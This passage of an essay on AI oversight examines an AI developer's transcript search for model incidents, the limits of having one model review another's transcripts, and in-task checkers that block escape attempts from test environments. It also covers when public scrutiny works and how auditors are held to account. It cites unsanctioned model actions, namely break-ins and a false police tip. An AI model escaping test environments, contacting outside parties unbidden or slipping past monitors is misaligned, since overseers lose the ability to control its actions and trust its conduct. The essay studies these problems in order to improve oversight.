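The four known incidents served as a small test of the search. It found all of them, but a search with only a 70% chance of catching each one would do the same about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). All four came from exercises built by the same outside partner, with the same faulty setup, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents. Claude was also reviewing Claude's own transcripts, and if a model doesn't recognise that an action is wrong when it takes it, a related model may not recognise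 it in the transcript.

Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The company considers the tip and the cases reported with it significantly less severe than the break-ins, so they don't contradict the earlier result. But someone who read the September post quickly could have concluded that there was nothing else to find.

AI checkers can also act during a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches for attempts to escape from a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much better than finding a message after 72 days, but someone must still decide beforehand what the checker should look for. When Anthropic reported the police tip, it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that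 its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### What to leave to the public

The public is a good judge of faults that many people meet in ordinary use and that look wrong to an ordinary person. A change in a chatbot's personality is a nearly ideal case, since every user encounters it and specialists are not much better at recognising it. The public can also catch false claims about published code or documents if a few outsiders have the skill and patience to check, as with Cursor's browser and OpenAI's safety framework. When a claim has a machine-checked proof, outsiders can judge it nearly as well as the company can.

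The harm done before a fault is found matters as much as the chance of finding it. Public scrutiny almost always starts after release, so it suits harm that people can undo. A wrong operating margin can stand for six days without hurting many people. Five days of flattery were mostly an embarrassment, though they may have been worse for a user with a real eating disorder. If a model could give substantial help to somebody building a biological weapon, an attack might be the first convincing public evidence of the danger. The gradual-release argument is weakest there, because a company can't learn from a mistake of that size and try again. Those risks justify access before release, a duty to look and the power to say no, despite the considerable burden these impose.

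Public scrutiny is just as poorly suited to catching rare errors in private tests, however mild. It is also likely to miss errors that affect only a few users who can't compare their experiences, such as bad advice in a language with few speakers. It is somewhat better suited to catching subtle errors in specialist work, because the audience may include the right specialist, but oversight shouldn't rely on that person happening to look.

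Outsiders can, however, watch the people who do have access. They don't need a laboratory to ask why a police force heard about a false tip nine days after the company did. From 1 January 2027, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, what the auditor may see and publish, and who can dismiss it.
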